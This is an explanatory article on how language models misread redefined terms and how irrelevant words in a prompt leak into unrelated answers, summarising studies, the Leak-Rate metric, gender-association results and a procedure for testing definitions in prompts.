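One of the contracts defines "Trademarks" as the names listed in an exhibit. Another clause requires the distributor to report any unauthorised use of the Trademarks. GPT-5.6 Terra had to decide whether the distributor must report someone who uses a similar name that isn't on the list. It answered incorrectly when it saw only the clause, which gives no sign that the word has a special meaning, and correctly when it also saw the definition.

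To measure how often this happens, Wu and Xiao invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Some terms were common words with a new meaning, some were made-up words, and some were common words with their usual meaning. The models answered 456 multiple-choice questions without seeing any definitions:

| Type of word | Errors by GPT-6 Astra | Errors by DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
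| Common word with a new meaning | 36.5% | 44.2% |
| Invented word | 12.7% | 25.3% |
| Common word with its usual meaning | 4.2% | 14.8% |

The invented words did not cause the most errors, which suggests that unfamiliarity was not the main problem. A model has to work out an invented word's meaning from the surrounding text, but it can fall back on a familiar word's usual meaning, which is wrong here. By the same reasoning, a catalogue that calls its blue paints "warm" is more likely to mislead a model than one that calls them "gricker".

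GPT-6 Astra thus followed almost every definition it was given but got more than a third of these questions wrong when the definition was missing. The two sets of questions are different, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a model that uses definitions well may not notice when it needs one.

### Why the model's confidence gives little warning

Ideally, a model would show uncertainty when it lacks a definition. People often check for this by asking the same question several times or by asking the model how confident it is.

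Wu and Xiao tried both with DeepSeek V4 Flash, using a larger set of 761 questions. At a temperature of 0, the model got 229 wrong. They then sampled ten more answers to each question at a temperature of 1. For 93 of the 229 errors, all ten samples repeated the same wrong answer. Taking the most common of the ten answers still left 142 errors. For common words with a new meaning, 65% of the errors remained after this vote, compared with 43% for words in their usual meaning.

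In another 61 cases, the first answer was wrong but all ten samples were correct. This is odd, because an answer probable enough to be sampled ten times in a row should also be the one the model gives at temperature 0. The two runs may have differed in some other way, so the exact share of stubborn errors is uncertain.

Wu and Xiao evaluated each warning signal by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen correct one. A perfect signal scores 1, and chance is 0.5. For common words with a new meaning, the AUROC was 0.56 for disagreement among the ten samples and 0.46 for the model's stated confidence. Neither result is clearly different from chance. Stated confidence worked better for invented words, with an AUROC of 0.72.

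Suppose one paint catalogue defines "warm" as blue, another uses the word in its ordinary sense, and both contain the sentence "Use a warm shade for the hall". If the model sees only this sentence, its input is the same for both catalogues, so its probabilities are the same, and so is any measure of confidence based on them. If it gives "red" a probability of 0.95 (an invented figure), ten samples will all be "red" about 60% of the time, whichever catalogue the sentence came from. The model can detect the redefinition only if the passage contains a clue, such as a capital letter or a strange use of the word.

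Asking a different model isn't a reliable check either, since models share the usual meanings of words. DeepSeek V4 Flash also missed 78% of the questions that GPT-6 Astra got wrong. If their errors had been unrelated, the figure would have been 29%.

Wu and Xiao also tested Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that reports its own confidence. On the invented vocabularies, Jev's confidence was more useful when the model had a definition, with its AUROC rising from 0.64 to 0.82. Part of the increase could be due to a change in the errors, because Jev made far fewer with a definition and they may have been of a different kind.

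### Where the definition should come from

If the definition is missing, it is tempting to ask the model to define the word itself before it answers. Wu and Xiao compared this with two better-informed alternatives on the same 761 questions:

| What DeepSeek V4 Flash received | Correct answers | Errors fixed | Correct answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No definition | 69.9% | | |
| The source's definition | 96.6% | 209 | 6 |
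| A summary that a model wrote from the source | 94.9% | 196 | 6 |
| Its own definition, written without the source | 70.8% | 86 | 79 |

Using the model's own definition changed many answers, but almost as many got worse as got better, as one would expect if the model wrote down the meaning it was already using. A model that defines "warm" for itself will probably mention heat, friendliness and red or orange, but not that this catalogue uses the word to mean blue.

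Some of the improvement from the source's definition could come from word matching: if the correct option shares words with the definition, a model can choose it without applying the rule. Wu and Xiao looked at 180 questions where word matching did not reveal the answer. On these, the source's definition still raised accuracy from 61.7% to 91.1%, while the model's own definition lowered it to 54.4%. The source clearly provides information the model lacks, although other clues in the wording of the options may still have helped.

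### Why contracts were harder

Definitions helped much less in real contracts. GPT-5.6 Terra answered 1,500 questions about them, and the contract's own definition raised its accuracy only from 78.7% to 84.0%. It fixed 163 errors, left 157 in place and made 83 correct answers wrong. (The set deliberately included many hard questions. Wu and Xiao estimate that the model would get 13% of their full collection wrong without definitions, rather than 21%.)

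A contract's definition is often incomplete by itself. It may refer to other clauses or to an exhibit, and in one case the necessary exhibit had been blacked out. Errors may also occur because the model applies a definition wrongly or the question is faulty. Wu and Xiao had a model sort the remaining 157 errors by cause. It attributed 53 to the word's usual meaning and 39 to faulty questions, but nobody has confirmed these labels.

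The type of question also mattered. On a separate set of 671 questions that Wu and Xiao built around the definitions, the original contract wording raised accuracy from 77.2% to 98.2%. Contract definitions can work very well when they contain what the question needs. A summary of the definition raised accuracy only to 90.3%, perhaps because it left out a condition or an exception.

All these results depend on answer keys that a language model wrote. Wu and Xiao had two other models check 20 questions of each type against the source. Both agreed with the key on 18 of the questions about invented vocabularies, but on only 13 of those about contracts. For questions about the jargon of Reddit communities, both agreed on only 3, mainly because the available text didn't settle the answer. One of the researchers then reviewed 27 questions, most of them disputed, and found that 14 were invalid or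 unsupported by the source. The results for invented vocabularies therefore seem fairly reliable, but some of the apparent errors in the contract tests may be mistakes in the key.

We also don't know how often a missing definition causes trouble in ordinary use, because Wu and Xiao wrote their questions to depend on definitions. Adding definitions hardly helped on two existing contract tests that were not designed this way. Accuracy on one rose by at most 1.1 points, and the score on the other, which measures how well a model extracts clauses, changed by no more than 0.3 points.

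### How to redefine "warm" in a prompt

Nobody has yet tested a complete method for "warm", but these results suggest the following procedure:

1. **Ask for the default.** Without giving your definition, ask the model what "warm" means in a paint catalogue. If its answer already matches yours, you don't need a definition.
2. **State the meaning once, with its scope.** For instance: "In this catalogue, a warm paint is one that contains more blue pigment than red. Outside the catalogue, 'warm' has its usual meaning." If the definition comes from a document, copy the original wording and include anything it refers to. Wu and Xiao found that stating the scope reduced some of the cases in which models applied a special meaning too widely.
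3. **Remove conflicting uses.** Replace "warm" in its ordinary sense with "heated" or "friendly", and delete any older definition. A catalogue of blue paints can't avoid the word "blue", so the effect of competing sentences has to be tested.
4. **Have a model look for conflicts.** In a separate prompt, ask whether any sentence contradicts the definition. In He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ConInstruct*, the best models were good at detecting conflicting instructions but rarely told users about them unprompted.
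5. **Compare the answers.** Write about 20 questions to which the old and new meanings give different answers, such as which of two paints is warmer. Ask each one in a fresh conversation with no definition, with the definition alone, and with the definition followed by the rest of the prompt.
6. **Check that the new meaning stays in its place.** Ask a few questions about a warm bath or a warm welcome, and one about the colour of the sky. The answers should be the usual ones.

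If the answers are the same with and without the definition, either the model isn't using the definition or the questions don't depend on it. If the definition works alone but not in the full prompt, a later sentence is probably interfering, and you can find it by removing sentences one at a time.

Twenty questions are enough to detect frequent failures to follow the definition, but they can easily miss rare ones. A model that follows the definition only 86% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting all 20 right (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). Detecting a 1% failure rate with the same reliability would take about 300 questions.

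## How to detect associations that leak into unrelated answers

In the prompt "My soup is still warm. Suggest a colour for my new car", the word "warm" is irrelevant to the request. If including it makes the model more likely to suggest red, the association between "warm" and "red" has leaked into an unrelated answer.

In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) named this problem semantic leakage, where an irrelevant word in the prompt influences the answer. In the example behind the title, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver".

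A single odd answer is weak evidence of leakage. Fast Data Science's *Semantic leakage* reports that neither GPT-4o nor GPT-3.5 gave that answer when tested with the same prompt. To measure leakage, we need to test many prompts and compare each answer with the one the model gives without the irrelevant word.

### The Leak-Rate

Gonen and colleagues compare answers in pairs:

1. Give the model a control prompt, such as "He works as a", and record the answer.
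2. Give it a test prompt that adds an irrelevant concept, such as "He likes yellow. He works as a".
3. Measure how similar each answer is to the concept, here "yellow".
4. Score the pair 1 if the test answer is more similar, 0 if the control answer is, and 0.5 if there is no difference.

The Leak-Rate is the average score, written as a percentage:

Leak-Rate = 100% × (sum of the scores) / (number of pairs)

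Here are four invented pairs for the concept "warm". Each control prompt is the second sentence alone.

| Test prompt | Control answer (similarity to "warm") | Test answer (similarity to "warm") | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| His soup is warm. His car is | blue (0.20) | red (0.35) | 1 |
| Her coat is warm. Her favourite song is | Yesterday (0.10) | Here Comes the Sun (0.30) | 1 |
| His office is warm. He works as a | teacher (0.15) | teacher (0.15) | 0.5 |
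| Her tea is warm. Her brother collects | candles (0.30) | stamps (0.10) | 0 |

The scores add up to 2.5, so the Leak-Rate is 62.5%. A model that doesn't leak should score about 50%, because either answer is equally likely to be the closer one. Four pairs are far too few to tell 62.5% from 50%. With 109 pairs, the number in the original test, a model that doesn't leak would score between about 41% and 59% in 95% of tests.

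The Leak-Rate can be higher than the share of answers that leak, because chance also adds to it. If a model leaks on half of the pairs and chance decides the rest, its Leak-Rate is 50% + 25% = 75%. The score also ignores the size of the effect, so a barely noticeable shift towards yellow counts as much as the answer "school bus driver".

### Leakage in 13 models

Gonen and colleagues wrote their 109 prompts by hand, using concepts such as colours, animals, foods and occupations. They tested 13 GPT and Llama models at four temperatures, with up to ten answers per prompt, and measured similarity with three embedding methods. Every model scored above 50% on every measure, with scores from 61% to 86%. GPT-4o scored 70%, 77% and 85% on the three measures.

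Llama models leaked more after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Leakage measured by BERTScore rose by 1 to 9 percentage points across the five pairs of models, and the increase was statistically significant in four of them. Gonen and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning favours specific answers over generic ones, but they did not test this. The Llama models also leaked most at a temperature of 0, so random sampling doesn't cause the leakage.

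A word can affect an unrelated answer through a meaning it doesn't have in the prompt. After a sentence in which a woman gave a colleague "the green light", GPT-3.5 described an envelope as bright green. In another answer, it wrote that a woman who got cold feet before speaking hurt her ankle the next day. Similarly, "She got a warm welcome" could make the model choose a red scarf, although "warm" here means friendly.

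*Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (Smilga, 2025) compared two kinds of leakage in four Qwen2.5 models. When a prompt mentioned a colour and asked for something else, such as a job, the average Leak-Rate was 74% on BERTScore. When a prompt contained a name or set phrase, such as "Ivory" or "rose-colored glasses", and asked for a colour, the average was 64%. The second figure is less certain because it comes from only 60 prompts.

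Associations also leak into longer answers. When Gonen and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a recipe to cook in a blue pan, it suggested blueberry pancakes. Peppers, tomatoes and paprika were far more common in recipes for a red pan. A story about a child named Coral took place by the sea, with seashells, crabs and dolphins.

### How far human judges support the score

The Leak-Rate depends on how the texts are compared. The three methods gave GPT-4o scores up to 15 points apart, and cosine similarity has the faults described earlier. The Leak-Rate can also count a harmless repetition as leakage. Smilga gives the example "The house was painted green. She saw a green house", where the second "green" refers back to the same house.

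To check the score, Gonen and colleagues recruited two native English speakers and did not tell them the purpose of the test. For each of 109 pairs of answers, the judges saw the concept and chose the answer more closely related to it, or neither. Llama-3-70B-Instruct's Leak-Rate was 66.7% based on their choices, compared with 71 to 77% on the automatic measures. Part of the gap may arise because the judges saw only answers generated at temperature 0, while the automatic figures cover all four temperatures.

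The judges also agreed with each other (Kendall's tau of 0.68) more than with the automatic score, BERTScore (0.39 on average). Kendall's tau runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. BERTScore is therefore good enough to show that a model leaks, but it is often wrong about individual pairs.

The judges assessed only whether an answer was related to the concept, not whether the relation was unreasonable. They would presumably have marked "marine biologist" as related to "dolphins" even if they thought it was a sensible guess about someone who likes dolphins.

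### When the word belongs to someone else

Perhaps the model infers what kind of person the prompt describes. A man who likes yellow might be slightly more willing to drive a yellow bus, and the model might exaggerate this tendency. If so, leakage should mostly disappear when the prompt says that someone else likes yellow.

Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested this with 246 prompts, each in three versions. The first used pronouns, as in "He likes koalas. His favorite food is". The second named the same person twice, and the third named two different people, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models still had Leak-Rates well above 50% in the third version, and four had higher rates there than in the second.

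The researchers then looked for the same effect in gender stereotypes. They chose 124 concepts with a stereotyped gender, such as a cosmetics store and a hardware store, and placed them in two kinds of sentence:

- In the direct version, the person engages with the concept, as in "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store". The control is "Someone shopped at some store".
- In the indirect version, the concept is only part of the scene, as in "Someone walked past a cosmetics store". The control is "Someone was walking down the street".

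In four models without instruction tuning, the direct version shifted the log-odds of a female next word, such as "She", versus a male one, such as "He", towards the stereotype by an average of 0.81. The indirect version shifted them by 0.66, so walking past the shop had 81% of the effect of shopping there. If the two genders had started out equally likely, these shifts would raise the probability of the stereotyped one to 69% and 66%.

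All nine models showed a similar pattern when asked outright for the person's likely gender. The indirect sentences shifted the answers 73% as much as the direct ones did. For concepts associated with women, the indirect sentences raised the share of "female" answers from 14% to 35%.

Chen and colleagues call it associative gender bias when a stereotyped concept affects the answer just by being in the scene. Most tests for gender bias would miss this because they attach the stereotype to the person they ask about.

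These results are strong evidence against the idea that the model is only profiling one person. Henry's taste in animals is almost no evidence of Michael's taste in food, and many men walk past cosmetics stores. Profiling could still explain the part of the shift that disappears in the indirect version. The controls are imperfect because walking past a gender-neutral place, such as a coffee shop, also made female words slightly more likely. This error largely cancels out in the averages because the concepts include both genders.

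A simpler explanation is that attention can draw on any earlier word, no matter whom that word describes. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that a model gives higher scores to words that have appeared in the prompt, even irrelevant or random ones, an effect it calls contextual entrainment. But entrainment concerns the repeated word itself, so the model also needs a learned association to get from "koalas" to "eucalyptus leaves".

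### Telling a model to ignore or hide a word

A general instruction to ignore irrelevant information has not reliably helped. In *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025) tested such an instruction on a related problem they call expression leakage, where the mood of an irrelevant sentence carries over into the answer. For example, they put "I lost my keys on the way here" before "Her passion is". A separate model then judged whether the answer was more negative than the answer to the control prompt.

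The paper tests six small instruction-tuned models on two sets of prompts, with and without the instruction. With the instruction, leakage fell in four of the twelve comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in two. The largest change was an increase, from 75% to 86%. The paper's introduction describes prompting as a remedy, but these figures don't support that.

Telling a model which word to avoid has a stronger effect, though not always the intended one. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave each of seven models a secret word and had it write a short story. The same model then read two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one that matched a given word. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

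| Writer | Correct when told not to reveal or hint at the word | Correct when told to avoid anything associated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% |

No story contained its secret word, but the theme often revealed it. When the word was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 described an old stringed instrument and a bow. The stronger instruction made most models overcorrect. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 had to hide "patience", it wrote about a man who smashed a plate and drove off at ninety miles an hour.

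A result far below 50% still carries information, because a reader that picks the right story only 25% of the time would be right 75% of the time if every choice were reversed. Only DeepSeek came close to 50% under the stronger instruction. But that instruction did make the exact word much harder to name. With up to 20 guesses per story, readers named it in 45 of 210 trials under the weaker instruction and in 2 of 210 under the stronger one.

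The weaker instruction still reduced leakage for most models. When Holtzman and West told five of the models their word without asking for secrecy, readers matched 97 to 100% of the stories from four of them. For Claude Opus 4.6, readers matched 78% with or without the instruction. Telling the writer to focus on a second word instead brought Llama 4 down to 51% for the real secret, but readers could then detect the second word 71% of the time.

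Short jokes did not leak, because the models tended to tell the same few jokes whatever the secret word was. Claude Opus 4.6 told a joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 words. The jokes' short length alone can't explain the lack of leakage, since answers in the original Leak-Rate test were often just a few words long. Leakage probably needs a question with many acceptable answers, so that a slight influence can change which one the model gives.

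The safest way to keep "warm" out of an answer is to leave it out of the prompt. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) compared texts written under an instruction not to mention a concept with texts from prompts that never named it. The word itself appeared in none of the texts written under the instruction and in 10% of the others, but the texts written under the instruction were slightly closer to the concept in meaning. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) also found that an instruction not to mention something can make it more accessible to the model straight afterwards, especially when a long text follows.

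### Whether larger models leak more

Later papers disagree about what Smilga found on model size. Köprü and colleagues describe the result as an increase in leakage with size in one place and as a negative correlation in another. These are Smilga's Leak-Rates for the four Qwen2.5 models:

| Parameters | Original prompts, BERTScore | Original prompts, SentenceBERT | Colour prompts, BERTScore | Colour prompts, SentenceBERT |
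|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 69% | 78% | 61% | 61% |
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 79% | 72% | 70% |
| 3 billion | 83% | 74% | 77% | 80% |
| 7 billion | 75% | 81% | 73% | 66% |

The smallest model leaked least in three of the four columns and second least in the fourth. Leakage showed no steady trend among the larger models. The 3-billion-parameter model's high scores come mostly from repeating words in the prompt, as when it described the candles on a cake with tangerine orange icing as "tangerine orange".

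The smallest model often gave the same answer whatever came before, so its low scores are not a sign of better judgement. For example, it wrote that the woman in the second sentence saw a tree in the yard whether the house in the first was black, green, brown or orange. A model that ignores the first sentence can't leak associations from it or use relevant information in it.

Köprü and colleagues tested the same instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models as Smilga but found the opposite trend. Between the 0.5-billion and 3-billion-parameter models, expression leakage fell from 77% to 67% on one set of prompts and from 82% to 69% on the other. Semantic leakage fell too, from 87% to 79% and from 91% to 79%. Unlike Smilga, Köprü and colleagues used a setting that discourages repetition, which would have lowered the 3-billion model's score. That doesn't explain why the smallest model leaked least in Smilga's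 study and most in theirs. One study also added named concepts to its prompts, while the other added emotional events.

In tests with secret words, however, leakage was more detectable in larger models. Holtzman and West found no detectable leakage in Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but 84% accuracy with 70 billion. In Gemma 3, accuracy rose from 59% at 4 billion parameters to between 83 and 84% at 12 and 27 billion. If the small models read their own stories, as in the main test, they may have leaked the words but failed to detect the leaks.

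Part of the disagreement may arise because "leakage" covers both repeating a word from the prompt and writing something related to it, and the two change differently with model size. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured both in 20 models from four families. Larger models were generally less likely to repeat a sentence from the prompt, except when it was a false statement about the question. But the larger the model, the more the prompt sentence raised the probability of other sentences on a similar topic. A Leak-Rate combines the two effects, so the result depends on which one the prompts elicit.

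Even repetition of words from the prompt doesn't always decrease with model size. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) put sentences such as "The water is warm" before "The capital of Germany is" and measured how much the score for "warm" rose. From the smallest to the largest Cerebras-GPT model, which has more than 100 times as many parameters, the boost for irrelevant words grew by about half, while the boost from false statements, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich", fell by about three quarters. These are older models, but the results show that a model can resist false claims without resisting irrelevant words, so each model needs to be tested separately, with prompts like those it will receive in use.

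### How to tell leakage from a reasonable inference

Some of the associations that the Leak-Rate counts are defensible. If a man likes dolphins, his father is perhaps a little more likely than average to be a marine biologist. People also tend to mention details for a reason, so a reader may expect the next sentence to build on them. Fiction often links details this way, as when a girl named Coral lives by the sea, and a story that ignored every earlier detail would be dull. Smilga argues that leakage can make text richer and more varied, and Gonen and colleagues say that it is not necessarily good or bad.

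Leaking associations into unrelated answers is harder to defend in an assistant that remembers its users. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tests whether assistants bring up personal details where they don't belong, such as a food preference at the start of an explanation of language models. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes questions unrelated to anything stored about the user, so any personal reference in the answer is a mistake.

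An ordinary control prompt shows that the added sentence changed the answer, but not which word caused the change or whether it was justified. A stricter control replaces only the suspect word. *Follow the Flow* (2025) uses this control on image generators, which can draw the wrong sense of an ambiguous word because of another word nearby. It counts a case as leakage only if the intended sense returns when a neutral word replaces the nearby word. By this standard, the image generator Nano Banana showed leakage on 26% of 110 prompts chosen to provoke it.

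For "warm", we can combine this with the change of person from Chen and colleagues' test. Each sentence below comes before "The colour of her new car is", and the probabilities are invented:

| First sentence | Probability of red | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Her brother likes long baths. | 0.20 | 0 |
| Her brother likes warm baths. | 0.30 | +0.54 |
| She likes warm baths. | 0.33 | +0.68 |
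| She likes warm colours. | 0.60 | +1.79 |

The first sentence is the control. It already includes the brother and the baths, so the increase in the second row comes from "warm". Since his bath is irrelevant to her car, this increase is leakage. The third row adds only 0.14, which is the most that an inference about her own tastes could explain. In the last row, "warm" is relevant, so we want a large increase.

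A single set of sentences could give a misleading result, so one would repeat the test with perhaps 50 sets on such topics as soup, coats and weather. The question should also match the model's intended use. A red car in a short story may be a matter of style, but if someone asks for the most likely colour of a real car, the temperature of her brother's bath should not affect the answer.
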